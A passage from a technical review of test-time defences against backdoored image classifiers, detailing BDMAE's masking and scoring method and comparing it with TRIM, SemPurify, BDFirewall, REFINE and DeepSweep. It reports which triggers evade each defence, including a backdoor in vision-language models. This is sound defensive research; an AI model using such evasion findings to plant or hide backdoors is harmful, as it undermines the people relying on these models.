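The window is 11x11 pixels, but it gives most weight to the centre, so Sun and colleagues put its effective size at about 5x5. Moving it across the image produces a map with one SSIM value per pixel. Kornia, an open-source image-processing library, has a function that returns such a map. BDMAE shrinks the map to 14x14, subtracts it from 1, and averages over the five rounds:

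S_sim = (1/5) * Σ [1 − resize(SSIM(x, fused image))]

A patch like the clean one above scores 0.14, and one like the trigger scores 0.97. A negative SSIM gives a score above 1, although Sun and colleagues define the scores as lying between 0 and 1. They observed minimum SSIM values between −0.6 and −0.2, depending on the dataset.

The similarity score works well for large, complex triggers because they change many pixels. In a 224x224 photograph, a one-pixel trigger occupies 1/256 of a patch and affects the SSIM map only within a few pixels, so shrinking the map can almost erase its effect.

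The score also depends on the MAE not reproducing the trigger. Sun and colleagues consider reproduction unlikely because the trigger is unrelated to the rest of the picture. It is safe to assume the MAE won't reproduce a trigger within one patch, since it never receives the trigger when it restores that patch. If a trigger spans four patches, a random mask that hides one of them leaves at least one of the other three visible 58% of the time, and the MAE could then extend the visible part into the hidden patch.

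### The label score

The same 25 restorations also go to the classifier. If a restoration gets a different label from the original image, every patch that its mask hid becomes more suspicious. The label score of a patch is the share of all 25 masks that both hid the patch and changed the label:

S_label = (1/25) * Σ m_i * [1 if the label changed, otherwise 0]

Suppose a trigger works until a mask hides every patch it touches. For a trigger that touches k patches, the chance of this is about 0.75^k. It is 75% for one patch, 32% for four and 8% for nine. (The exact figures for four and nine are 31% and 7%, because each mask hides exactly 147 patches and every patch it hides leaves fewer places for the rest.)

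A 3x3 square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image becomes 21x21 pixels after resizing and overlaps four patches. Elsewhere in the image, the same square can overlap up to nine. A 15x15 icon on a 224x224 photograph usually overlaps four.

The table shows what 25 random masks would typically produce, assuming the MAE always restores the object well enough for the classifier to recognise it.

| Patches touched | Masks that change the label | Score of trigger patches | Average score of other patches | Other patches that tie with the trigger |
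|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.76 | 0.57 | About 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.24 | About 18 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | About 102 |

The other patches score above zero because each label-changing mask also hides about three quarters of them. When 19 masks change the label, very few other patches are under all 19. But more than half are under both masks when only two change the label, so the score barely helps locate the trigger. This is why the label score suits small triggers.

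A large trigger is also hard to find if it is fragile. If losing any one of four patches disabled the trigger, 99.6% of random masks would change the label, and trigger patches and clean patches would both score about 0.75. Real triggers probably lie between these extremes.

Sun and colleagues tested checkerboard triggers of different sizes on CIFAR-10, and the results fit these roles. The similarity score alone did poorly on a single-pixel trigger, and the label score alone got worse as the trigger grew. The label score also needed more rounds. Two were enough for the similarity score because its maps barely changed from one round to the next.

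### Testing the suspicious patches

After the random masks, trigger patches tend to score higher than clean ones, but the difference is often small, and many clean patches score high by chance. BDMAE therefore refines the two scores separately, running ten more tests for each with masks aimed at the suspicious patches.

First it selects the L patches with the highest scores. Sun and colleagues call these patches the meta mask. For the similarity score, L is the number of patches that score at least 0.2. For the label score, L is the sum of all the scores, which equals 147 times the share of random masks that changed the label. In the four-patch example, this is 147 * 8/25, or about 47. The meta mask stays the same for all ten rounds, and patches outside it keep their original scores.

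Each round then has four steps:

1. Start a new mask with the highest-scoring patch.
2. Add patches from the meta mask one at a time until the new mask contains L/2 of them. Each time, choose the patch with the highest value of (S + 0.5a) * u. Here S is its score, a is 1 if it shares an edge with a patch already in the mask and 0 otherwise, and u is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Restore the image with only these patches hidden, and get the classifier's label for the result.
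4. If the label differs from that of the original image, add 0.05 to the scores of the hidden patches and subtract 0.05 from those of the other patches in the meta mask. If the label is the same, subtract 0.05 from the hidden patches and add 0.05 to the others.

Since each mask hides half of the meta mask, the average score stays the same. Only the differences between patches change.

Step 2 adds 0.5 to the scores of patches adjacent to the mask so that the mask grows in connected pieces, because most local triggers are continuous. A non-adjacent patch with a score of 0.32 can reach at most 0.32. An adjacent patch with the same score gets 0.82 * u, which exceeds 0.32 whenever u is above 0.39. With several adjacent patches, at least one usually exceeds 0.32. The random numbers still occasionally let the mask jump to another part of the image, which is necessary to cover a trigger in several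 pieces. Sun and colleagues found that removing the preference for adjacent patches made the defence worse against the sample-specific triggers of the input-aware attack.

In the four-patch example, the mask contains about 23 of the 47 patches. Suppose it covers the whole trigger in seven of the ten rounds, so the label changes and each trigger patch gains 7 * 0.05 = 0.35. In the other three rounds, the visible part of the trigger still works, so the label stays the same and any masked trigger patch loses 0.05. Even a trigger patch masked in all three loses only 0.15 and ends at 0.32 + 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.52. A clean patch masked in about half of each kind of round stays near its starting score of 0.24, so the gap between the two grows from 0.08 to about 0.28.

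Masks that cover the trigger often cover clean patches next to it, so the scores of those patches tend to rise too. The repaired area is therefore somewhat larger than the trigger.

Refinement cannot make the label score work for a nine-patch trigger. Two label changes give L = 147 * 2/25, or about 12, but 111 patches tie for the highest score. A meta mask of 12 patches would contain only about one of the nine trigger patches, so refinement would miss nearly all of the trigger. Finding triggers of this size therefore depends on the similarity score.

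The tests look for the backdoor's effect on the label, so they may not find everything the attacker added. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a photograph of a dog has a trigger made of coloured lines. The repair removed a red line and left a blue one, but the classifier still recognised the dog.

### Replacing the patches

BDMAE averages the two refined scores for each patch:

S = (S_sim + S_label) / 2

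The best threshold for deciding which patches to replace depends on the image's resolution, the attack and the trigger's size. A blind defender has no examples to tune it on, so BDMAE uses five thresholds: 0.6, 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4. For each threshold, it makes a mask that hides every patch scoring at or above it. The masks are nested, so each one includes every patch hidden at a higher threshold.

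Before using the masks, BDMAE counts the patches that pass the lowest threshold. If more than 49 patches (25% of the image) pass, it raises all five thresholds in small steps until no more than 49 do. Sun and colleagues set this limit because they reason that the trigger should not dominate the image. The limit also prevents BDMAE from fully removing a blended trigger, which touches all 196 patches.

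The MAE then restores the image once with each mask, and BDMAE combines the five results using the same fusion formula as before. In the four-patch example, the final scores might be:

| Patch | Similarity score | Label score | Average | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the trigger | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.66 | All five |
| Next to the trigger | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 and 0.4 |
| Elsewhere | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 | None |

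The colour of each pixel under the trigger is the average of five restorations, and next to the trigger it is the average of two. Elsewhere no mask hides the pixel, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Sun and colleagues say that these areas stay intact, so an implementation has to copy the original pixels there instead of using the formula.

The fusion never mixes a patch's original pixels into its replacement, so a patch that passes only the 0.4 threshold is replaced as completely as one that passes all five. The lowest threshold alone therefore determines which patches are replaced, and the higher ones affect only what the replacements look like. The higher thresholds' masks hide less of the surroundings, so the MAE has more of the original image to work from. But a trigger patch with a score of 0.5 remains visible under the 0.6 mask and could influence how the MAE reconstructs the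 patches next to it.

Finally, the classifier labels the combined image, and the system returns that label.

Refinement makes the method less sensitive to the choice of thresholds. Before refinement, the trigger patches in this example had a similarity score of 0.60 and a label score of 0.32. These would average only 0.46, about the same as the clean neighbours' average after refinement. Sun and colleagues tried single fixed thresholds on several datasets. The range that worked was narrow and varied between tasks before refinement, and was wider after it.

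### The cost of one image

The number of classifier queries and MAE restorations follows from these settings:

| Step | Restorations | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the original image | 0 | 1 |
| Random masks, 5x5 | 25 | 25 |
| Refining the similarity score | 10 | 10 |
| Refining the label score | 10 | 10 |
| Five thresholds | 5 | 0 |
| Label of the repaired image | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 47 |

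The pseudocode that Sun and colleagues published almost agrees with this count. It calculates both scores from the same 25 restorations, so the random masks count only once. But the refinement procedure runs once per score and queries the original label again each time, which brings the total to 49 queries unless the program stores the label from the first time. The loops also run "from 0 to" the number of repetitions, which would mean 36 random masks and 11 refinements per score if both ends counted. The formulas divide by 25, so Sun and colleagues clearly intended the shorter loops.

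A user who pays a cloud service per query would pay about 47 times as much for each image. The delay doesn't have to grow as much, because many of the steps can run in parallel. All the random masks can be processed in one batch, and so can the five final restorations. The refinement rounds must run in order, since each depends on the scores from the previous round, but the rounds for the two scores can run in parallel. The queries therefore take 12 sequential batches: one for the original image and the random masks, ten for refinement and one for the repaired image.

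Half of the restorations also take more computation than the others. The encoder processes only visible patches, and a random mask leaves 49 of the 196 patches visible. The masks used for refinement leave at least 98 visible, and those used for the final repair leave at least 147. The decoder always processes all 196, but in the default design it needs less than a tenth as much computation per patch as the Large model's encoder.

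### Leaving clean images and clean models alone

BDMAE runs the same steps on every image, so it relies on the scores to avoid altering clean ones. If nothing is wrong with an image, the restorations should look like the original and keep its label, so both scores should be low. A patch can be replaced only if its two scores average at least 0.4. If hiding patches never changes the label, the label score is zero everywhere, so a patch would need a similarity score of at least 0.8 to reach that average.

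The meta mask gives further protection. If no random mask changes the label, L is zero for the label score, so there is nothing to refine. For the similarity score, some clean patches with fine detail may exceed 0.2 and enter the meta mask, but each test that hides them without changing the label lowers their scores. The highest-scoring patch is always under the mask, so it loses 0.05 in each such test until another patch scores higher.

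If no patch passes the thresholds, the repaired image is identical to the original, so the program could return the original label without another query.

The same reasoning applies when a classifier with no backdoor receives a triggered image. The similarity score may be high at the trigger, but hiding the trigger does not change the label, so the label score stays low and lowers the average. Replacing the trigger anyway would usually do little harm, because the trigger is not part of the object. On CIFAR-10, the Base version reduced the accuracy of classifiers without a backdoor from 93.8% to 93.1%.

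These protections depend on the MAE restoring clean content accurately. Kaiming He and colleagues found that it can fill gaps with something plausible that differs from the original. Suppose a mask hides the "3" on a sign with a speed limit of 30, and the MAE draws an "8" instead. The restoration no longer resembles the original, and the label changes from 30 to 80. Both scores rise at the digit, as they would at a trigger. The refinement tests would then raise them further, because hiding the digit keeps changing the label. BDMAE can't tell the digit from a trigger, because hiding either one changes the classifier's label. Large photographs are also a problem, because their fine detail can give ordinary patches high similarity scores.

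## How well does masked restoration remove triggers, and which ones get through?

BDMAE looks for a small region that is out of place and controls the label, so it should work well against patches and poorly against triggers that cover the whole image. Tests by its designers and by other researchers mostly support this, though some local triggers also get through.

### Small patches and icons

Sun and colleagues tested BDMAE on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, VGGFace2 faces, and subsets of 10, 50 and 100 ImageNet classes. They planted each backdoor by adding the trigger to 10% of the training images. The triggers were white or coloured squares of 1x1 to 3x3 pixels, plus 15x15 icons on the larger photographs. They repeated each experiment 14 times on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and six times on the larger datasets, varying the target label or the starting weights. They used the same BDMAE settings throughout.

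The table gives clean accuracy and then recovered accuracy, in percent, averaged over the triggers.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 / 0.9 | 98.5 / 1.4 | 95.5 / 0.0 |
| Strong blur | 63.6 / 60.0 | 97.7 / 94.9 | 95.2 / 10.4 |
| PatchCleanser | 89.9 / 43.9 | 95.0 / 10.0 | 93.0 / 43.0 |
| BDMAE (Base) | 92.5 / 90.8 | 98.2 / 95.3 | 91.3 / 92.0 |

BDMAE was the only one of these defences to work on all three datasets. Its GTSRB result is weaker evidence than the other two, because a simple blur did almost as well there. Blurring removes the tiny square triggers but leaves traffic signs legible. The same blur badly degraded the objects in CIFAR-10 images, and it barely changed the icon triggers on faces, which are much wider than its 3x3 window.

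ShrinkPad was unreliable. On CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 45.0% with light padding and 57.9% with heavy padding, so the stronger transformation did not help.

PatchCleanser, which comes from work on adversarial patches, covers part of the image with one mask and then moves a second mask around. If the first mask hides the patch, the label should stay the same wherever the second one goes. But the classifier sometimes gave an unrelated wrong label, so the test failed and PatchCleanser returned the majority label, which was usually the attacker's. Sun and colleagues tried a variant that takes a vote over all the predictions in such cases. It raised recovered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 86.1% but cut clean accuracy to 57.6%.

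Sun and colleagues also compared BDMAE with DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure adds a little noise to the whole image, then uses the network to remove it. On 500 CIFAR-10 images it left an ASR of about 16%, compared with less than 1% for BDMAE. They note that DiffPure was designed for adversarial changes too faint to notice, and that a visible trigger is harder to remove. Enlarging the images probably makes this worse. DiffPure's network works at 256x256, so a 2x2 square becomes a solid 16x16 block that light noise does not hide. DiffPure also altered facial features and sometimes failed to restore the digits on traffic signs.

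BDMAE's results did not depend much on the classifier. With three architectures on VGGFace2, the Base version left an ASR of 1.6% to 5.2%.

On ImageNet, recovered accuracy with the Base version was 81.1% for 10 classes, 70.1% for 50 and 67.9% for 100. With 100 classes and a single coloured pixel as the trigger, ASR was only 0.6%, so most of the remaining errors came from the repair or the classifier's ordinary mistakes rather than from surviving triggers. The repair also damaged clean ImageNet photographs.

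The detailed results suggest that the label score does most of the work on large photographs. For one icon on the 100-class subset, the Large version gave these results:

| Scores used | Recovered accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46.4 | 31.8 |
| Label only | 76.3 | 0.1 |
| Both | 71.4 | 0.4 |

Adding the similarity score made the defence slightly worse here, presumably because it marked fine detail for replacement.

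### Fragmented and faint local triggers

Sun and colleagues then tried three attacks whose triggers are harder to locate. The input-aware attack, which uses sample-specific triggers, was the most resistant. On CIFAR-10, its ASR was 10.5% with the Base version and 13.0% with the Large version, and recovered accuracy was about 80%. On GTSRB, its ASR was 21.4% with Base and 27.4% with Large.

These triggers often consist of several pieces. If a trigger touches 12 of the image's 196 patches and works until all 12 are hidden, only about 3% of random masks disable it. On average, that is fewer than one of the 25 masks BDMAE uses, so the label score provides almost no information about the trigger. Heavy ShrinkPad stopped the CIFAR-10 triggers slightly better than BDMAE, with an ASR of 7.1%, but its ASR on GTSRB was still 32.5%.

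The label-consistent attack poisons only training images that already have the target label, so no label looks wrong. Its trigger in this test was a small checkerboard in each corner. BDMAE worked well against it, keeping both clean and recovered accuracy on GTSRB above 93%. On CIFAR-10, even a light blur cut ASR from 99.5% to 0.7%, probably because blurring a checkerboard turns it grey.

The third attack, called "Blended", blended random pixels faintly into a 15x15 patch in the lower right corner of the image. On ten ImageNet classes, BDMAE reduced its ASR from 68.4% to 17.3% with the Base version and 14.3% with the Large version. Light ShrinkPad reduced it further, to 4.8%. These results don't show how well either defense handles a trigger that fills the image.

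### Why a pattern across the whole image escapes

Sun and colleagues state that BDMAE is meant for local triggers. Both of its scores depend on contrast between a few suspicious patches and the rest of the image, and a trigger that covers the whole image doesn't create that contrast.

Take the similarity score first. In the earlier example, a window of clean image had an SSIM of 0.86 and a score of 0.14, while a window over a solid trigger scored 0.97. Suppose an attacker instead blends random noise over the whole picture at 20% strength. The picture's own contrast falls to 80%, which multiplies the variances and covariance by 0.64. Noise spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so it adds 0.2² * 1/12 = 0.0033 to the variance of the triggered image. If the MAE restores the picture as accurately as in the clean example and leaves out the noise,

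SSIM = (0.0384 + 0.0009) / (0.0289 + 0.0192 + 0.0009) = 0.80

The score rises only from 0.14 to 0.20, and it rises across the whole image. Smooth patterns may raise it even less. A random mask leaves 49 patches visible, each containing part of a blended cartoon, and the MAE can use them to reconstruct the cartoon in the masked patches.

The label score fails in one of two ways. If the pattern in the 49 visible patches is enough to activate the backdoor, no mask changes the label, so every patch has a label score of zero. The average of the two scores is then about 0.1, and BDMAE returns the image unchanged. If the visible part is not enough, every mask changes the label and every patch scores about 0.75. Most of the image may then pass the lowest threshold, but BDMAE can replace at most 49 patches, so it replaces a nearly arbitrary quarter of the image and leaves the pattern in the rest.

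Warping is even harder to remove because it adds no foreign content. The visible patches are warped too, so a good restoration continues the warped edges. Abbasi and colleagues note a related problem in detection generally, where blended and invisible triggers often look like normal variation between images.

### Independent retests

Two other groups have since tested BDMAE against several kinds of trigger. The 2025 columns below come from Chen and colleagues, who compared it with their own defence, REFINE, on CIFAR-10 and 50 ImageNet classes. The 2026 columns come from Yu and colleagues, whose SemPurify tests also used GTSRB and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. All figures are ASRs in percent with BDMAE applied.

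| Trigger | CIFAR-10 (2025) | ImageNet (2025) | CIFAR-10 (2026) | GTSRB (2026) | Imagenette (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Patch trained to survive physical changes | 3.8 | 9.0 | 16.1 | 0.3 | 20.5 |
| Label-consistent | 4.6 | 10.7 | – | – | – |
| Adaptive-Patch | 10.3 | 69.4 | – | – | – |
| Blended | 84.8 | 96.1 | 30.5 | 17.7 | 57.0 |
| Blended cartoon | – | – | 97.0 | 98.2 | 0.7 |
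| Warping | 99.9 | 94.8 | 57.3 | 14.6 | 98.4 |
| Rotation | 100 | 100 | – | – | – |

Both groups confirm that BDMAE removes ordinary patches. In the 2026 tests with BadNets patches, recovered accuracy was 86.2% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on GTSRB.

However, BDMAE did not always remove local triggers. Adaptive-Patch, a visible attack designed to make poisoned training images hard to detect, kept an ASR of 69.4% on ImageNet. "Adaptive" refers to evading that detection, not to knowledge of BDMAE.

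Masked restoration fails most clearly on rotation triggers. The trigger is the angle of the whole picture, so there is no region to remove, and an MAE given parts of a rotated photograph fills in the rest at the same angle.

The groups' results differ most for blending and warping. For blending, the pattern probably matters, because the lower 2026 figures are for random noise, while on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB a cartoon at half the strength almost always got through. Even where the attack rarely succeeded, many images were still misclassified. On CIFAR-10, recovered accuracy for blended noise was only 30.1%, so at least 39% of the images got a wrong label that the attacker had not chosen. The cartoon on Imagenette is a more extreme case, with an ASR of 0.7% but a recovered accuracy of 42.7%.

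Yu and colleagues created the warping trigger with a distortion grid as fine as the image. This trigger may be more fragile than one made with a smoother distortion, which would explain why replacing part of the image sometimes disabled it.

A third retest used models that answer questions about images or write captions for them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, planted backdoors that made such a model output "You have been hacked lol." They tested BDMAE using only its similarity score. Across four datasets, 27% to 88% of BadNets patches still worked, as did 96% to 100% of blended and warped triggers. The high figures for patches fit the ImageNet results above, where similarity alone was also a poor guide. The different kind of model may also have contributed, since Zhang and colleagues found that altering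 pixels was much less effective at disabling these backdoors than changing how the model distributes its attention.

Sun and colleagues suggest countering whole-image triggers by transforming the image before BDMAE processes it, and cite a method called ZIP. ZIP damages the image, for example by blurring it, and then restores it with a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that ZIP's strengths nearly complement BDMAE's. ZIP's ASR was 3.7% for blending and 7.6% for warping, but 90.1% for the label-consistent attack. The two methods are less complementary on ImageNet, where 93.0% of blended triggers also got past ZIP. Sun and colleagues left the combination for future work.

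### TRIM: testing one region at a time

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy keep the idea of local repair but drop the random masks. Their 2026 method, TRIM, divides the image into regions that follow the outlines of objects and then tests each region separately:

1. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network for outlining objects, splits the image into regions. TRIM discards those that cover more than 25% of the image.
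2. It fills in one remaining region at a time and asks the classifier for a label.
3. If the label changes, it marks that region as suspicious.
4. It returns to the original image, repairs all the marked regions together, and gets the final label.

In one example, a sticker made the classifier label a stop sign as "turn left". Removing the letters S, T, O and P one by one, or parts of the pole, did not change that label, but removing the sticker changed it to "stop".

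TRIM fills regions in small images with OpenCV's inpainting function, which spreads nearby colours into the gap. For large photographs it uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that can generate plausible new content. One Stable Diffusion repair took 5.87 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for OpenCV. To save time, TRIM stores a description of every region it has tested and reuses the result when a similar region appears. After 1,000 images, 10% of regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ten ImageNet classes still needed inpainting.

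Against five attacks with 3x3 triggers, TRIM reduced average ASR from 97.9% to 3.8% on CIFAR-10, but average clean accuracy also fell, from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ImageNet, average ASR fell from 78.5% to 5.1%, although one of the five attacks had worked only 10.5% of the time without the defense. The tables do not include recovered accuracy, so it is unclear how often the model gave repaired images their true label.

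Input-aware triggers were again the hardest to remove, with an ASR of 16.3% on CIFAR-10. Stored descriptions are little help when every image has a different trigger. TRIM may also miss triggers when an image contains two and either one is enough to change the model's prediction, because removing one leaves the label unchanged. BDMAE's random masks can hide both at once. TRIM still cut ASR to 3.5% in a test with two triggers, so this problem was uncommon there.

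The "Blended" triggers on CIFAR-10 were also 3x3 pixels, so their 6.1% ASR does not show that TRIM can handle whole-image patterns. A pattern across the whole picture has no outline of its own, and TRIM never tests regions above its size limit.

TRIM is also sensitive to its settings. With a 24x24 patch on ImageNet, the undefended classifier's clean accuracy was 79.1%. With TRIM, it was 73.1% when the similarity required to reuse a verdict was 0.95, 62.0% at 0.90 and 24.9% at 0.80. Accuracy probably fell because TRIM misidentified ordinary regions as triggers it had stored. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe TRIM as robust across a wide range of settings, but their clean accuracy figures for this test do not support that.

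BDMAE and TRIM were not tested in the same experiments. Judging by their separate results, BDMAE is at least as good as TRIM against small patches and input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10, though the classifiers and triggers differed.

### SemPurify and BDFirewall: treating the whole image

SemPurify, the defence by Yu and colleagues, blurs the entire image to disrupt any pattern, rather than trying to find the trigger. It then uses Stable Diffusion to restore the lost detail. As with DiffPure, the difficulty is stopping the diffusion model from inventing content.

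SemPurify therefore gives the model three kinds of guidance. The blurred image supplies the layout, and a separate image-tagging network supplies a list of words describing the picture and a more detailed numerical description of its features. The tagging network receives the unblurred image, including the trigger, but has no backdoor of its own. In one example, a BadNets patch made the classifier label a church as a dog. The patch added "daylight" and "lead to" to the tags, but nothing related to dogs.

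The table compares the average results of SemPurify and BDMAE over the five attacks in the 2026 columns above. Each cell gives recovered accuracy, then ASR, both in percent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDMAE | 45.9 / 40.3 | 65.7 / 26.2 | 44.8 / 35.7 |
| SemPurify | 85.0 / 1.2 | 85.8 / 2.4 | 82.6 / 3.2 |

SemPurify and BDMAE differ mainly on blended and warped triggers. For the blended cartoon on CIFAR-10, recovered accuracy was 83.2% with SemPurify and 2.8% with BDMAE. For BadNets patches, the two were equal on CIFAR-10, at 86.2%, and BDMAE was better on GTSRB, at 97.7% compared with 92.8%. Rebuilding an entire traffic sign doesn't help when the trigger is a small square that BDMAE can find.

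SemPurify makes no extra queries to the classifier, but it took 0.51 seconds per image and used 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory. BDMAE took 0.21 seconds per image and used less than half a gigabyte.

The detailed description seems to matter more than the tags. Recovered accuracy for BadNets patches on Imagenette was 69.2% with tags alone and 83.4% with the description alone. Using both raised recovered accuracy against the blended cartoon from 72.6% to 77.7%. For warping, adding the tags lowered it from 82.7% to 76.9% in this comparison, although the paper's main results give 82.3% for the same combination.

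In *BDFirewall*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combine local and whole-image repair. They agree that local repair cannot remove a faint overlay, because the overlay mixes with every part of the picture. They also object to the number of queries BDMAE makes; BDFirewall makes none. It first finds and inpaints visible patches. For overlays, it treats the picture as noise, so that a denoising network recovers the trigger, which BDFirewall then subtracts from the image. Finally, it adds light noise to break up nearly invisible triggers and cleans the result with a single diffusion step. Unlike BDMAE and SemPurify, it needs a small set of clean images similar to those the classifier handles.

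### Attackers who know about the restoration

The BDMAE, TRIM and SemPurify experiments above tested existing attacks, which were not designed to evade these defences. An attacker who expects an MAE or a diffusion model in front of the classifier might achieve a higher ASR than the low ones reported.

Chen and colleagues did run such a test on REFINE, which also rebuilds the whole image but changes what the labels mean. Its autoencoder might alter a picture of a cat so that the classifier outputs "truck", and a fixed table then converts "truck" back to "cat". The autoencoder therefore doesn't have to preserve the image's original features, including the trigger's. In ordinary tests, REFINE kept ASR below 3% for all seven attacks in the 2025 columns, including rotation.

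For the informed attack, they trained a backdoored classifier against a simulated copy of REFINE. The real defence still worked, and the extra training made the classifier less accurate even without a defence. They attribute the defence's success mostly to the conversion table, which the defender chooses freely and the attacker cannot predict. BDMAE has only its random masks to keep an attacker guessing, because its MAE is public and its settings are published. REFINE's success is therefore weak evidence that BDMAE would also withstand an informed attack.

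## Can the classifier be retrained to accept altered images?

Most preprocessors leave the classifier unchanged, so their output has to suit a network trained only on ordinary images. VIF's loss includes a classification term that adapts the filter to the classifier. *DEEPSWEEP* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead adapts the classifier to altered images.

DeepSweep fine-tunes the classifier on altered images. It alters them with fixed functions, such as filters and small shifts, instead of rebuilding them with a learned network.

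### Choosing the image changes

Qiu and colleagues started with 71 standard functions, including flips, crops, compression and added noise, and used three backdoored classifiers to search for useful ones. Two of the classifiers were for CIFAR-10. One had a faint pattern across the image as its trigger, and the other had a small patch in the corner. The third classifier identified 83 celebrities in the PubFig dataset, and its trigger was a watermark across the photograph.

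The search had five steps:

1. Apply each function on its own to 200 clean and 200 triggered images per classifier, without retraining.
2. Discard any function that doesn't keep clean accuracy above 70% on all three classifiers.
3. Rank the rest by average ASR and keep the best six.
4. Apply all six, one after another, to 10,000 clean images, and fine-tune each classifier on them for five passes through the data.
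5. Test combinations of the six on triggered images with the fine-tuned classifiers, and use the combination with the lowest average ASR as the preprocessor.

Without a defence, average ASR was 98.8%. No single function came close to solving the problem:

| Function | Average ASR (%) | In the final preprocessor |
|---|---|---|
| Random shift, rotation and scaling | 58.3 | Yes |
| Median filter on a brightened image | 59.5 | Yes |
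| Median filter on a shrunken image | 67.1 | Yes |
| Random shrinking and padding | 73.8 | No |
| Median filter with increased contrast | 78.3 | No |
| Lens-like distortion | 89.2 | No |

Even the sixth-best function stopped few triggers, so only five of the 71 could bring average ASR below 89% without breaking the accuracy rule.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a window around it, here 5x5 pixels. A white 3x3 square fills at most 9 of the 25 positions in any window, so it disappears on a darker background. A 5x5 square, the size of the BadNets trigger in these experiments, shrinks to 13 pixels if it is away from the image's edge. The second filter runs on the image at 80% of its original size, where those 13 pixels shrink to about eight. If its window is also 5x5, they fill less than half of any window and should disappear too.

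Qiu and colleagues expect the brightening to help the first filter smooth dark areas, but the filter selects the same pixel with or without it. The median depends only on which pixels are darker than others, and brightening does not change that. Any benefit must therefore come from the change in the trigger's brightness.

The last function shifts the image by up to 16% of its width and height, rotates it by up to 4 degrees and rescales it by up to 16%. This can move a corner trigger partly outside the image.

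### Results on eight attacks

Qiu and colleagues then tested the defence on five more backdoors that they had not used in the search. The table lists clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent.

| Trigger and dataset | Role | Without defence | With DeepSweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern, CIFAR-10 | Search | 90.0 / 98.5 | 81.0 / 18.0 |
| Small patch, CIFAR-10 | Search | 89.5 / 99.0 | 82.5 / 8.0 |
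| Watermark, PubFig | Search | 96.0 / 100 | 91.0 / 1.0 |
| Watermark, CIFAR-10 | Validation | 83.0 / 100 | 78.5 / 4.5 |
| Coloured square, CIFAR-10 | Validation | 88.0 / 100 | 78.0 / 4.0 |
| Coloured square, PubFig | Validation | 95.5 / 100 | 87.0 / 1.5 |
| White square, GTSRB | Validation | 96.0 / 98.5 | 90.5 / 3.5 |
| White square (all-target attack), CIFAR-10 | Validation | 87.5 / 67.0 | 76.5 / 2.0 |

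On average, ASR fell from 95.4% to 5.3% and clean accuracy from 90.7% to 83.1%. Each of the five earlier defences in the comparison left an average ASR of at least 38.9%. DeepSweep did as well on the validation attacks as on the search attacks, so the functions it selected do not work only on the three triggers used in the search.

However, each figure comes from only 200 images. An accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about ±5.5 points, and an ASR of 1.5% means three images. The fall in ASR is much too large to be due to chance, but small differences between versions of the defence could be. For example, the three functions in the final preprocessor beat the full set of six by only five triggered images out of 600.

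Qiu and colleagues did not report recovered accuracy, so we don't know how many triggered images the classifier labelled correctly. They excluded triggers that are natural parts of a scene, such as a pair of glasses or a green car, and did not test warping.

They also did not test an attacker who knows about the defence. They expect its randomness to make such attacks difficult, but only one of the three functions used at inference is random. An attacker can also train a trigger to survive such changes. Chen and colleagues tested ShrinkPad on 50 ImageNet classes and found an ASR of 2.7% for an ordinary patch but 56.7% for a patch trained to withstand physical changes. DeepSweep's fine-tuning might help against such a patch.

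### Preprocessing or fine-tuning?

For the three search attacks, Qiu and colleagues also tested each stage separately. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent.

| Defence | Faint pattern, CIFAR-10 | Small patch, CIFAR-10 | Watermark, PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 / 98.5 | 89.5 / 99.0 | 96.0 / 100 |
| Six functions at inference, no fine-tuning | 61.0 / 42.0 | 64.5 / 13.5 | 40.0 / 36.0 |
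| Fine-tuning only | 78.5 / 39.0 | 80.0 / 11.0 | 90.0 / 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning and six functions | 79.0 / 20.5 | 80.5 / 8.0 | 84.0 / 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning and three functions | 81.0 / 18.0 | 82.5 / 8.0 | 91.0 / 1.0 |

Applying the six functions without fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 25 to 56 points. With fine-tuning, the drop was only 9 to 12 points, so fine-tuning recovered between 62% and 79% of the loss. Most of the altered images still contained enough of the object to identify it, but before fine-tuning, the classifier had never been trained on images like these.

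The same is probably true of learned reconstruction. If the weights are open, a defender could fine-tune the classifier on the output of an autoencoder or a masked autoencoder and recover some of the lost accuracy. But retraining can't restore details that the preprocessor has erased, such as the digit on a speed-limit sign. Sun and colleagues also point out that a black-box classifier can't be retrained.

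Fine-tuning also seems to have removed more of the backdoor than preprocessing did. Fine-tuning alone reduced average ASR on the three search attacks to 16.7%, compared with 30.5% for the six functions alone, and disabled the watermark completely.

But fine-tuning alone failed against the coloured square on PubFig, where ASR stayed at 100%. The full defence cut it to 1.5%, so the preprocessing was essential here. ShrinkPad achieved the same ASR on this backdoor without retraining and kept clean accuracy at 94.0%, 7 points higher than DeepSweep. Each stage can therefore stop backdoors that the other misses, but fine-tuning can reduce accuracy where a simple transformation would be enough.

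Qiu and colleagues did not test the final three functions without fine-tuning. Those three would probably have reduced accuracy less than all six. They also did not fine-tune the same classifiers on unaltered images, which would have shown whether the alterations helped to remove the backdoor.

### Fine-tuning on ordinary images

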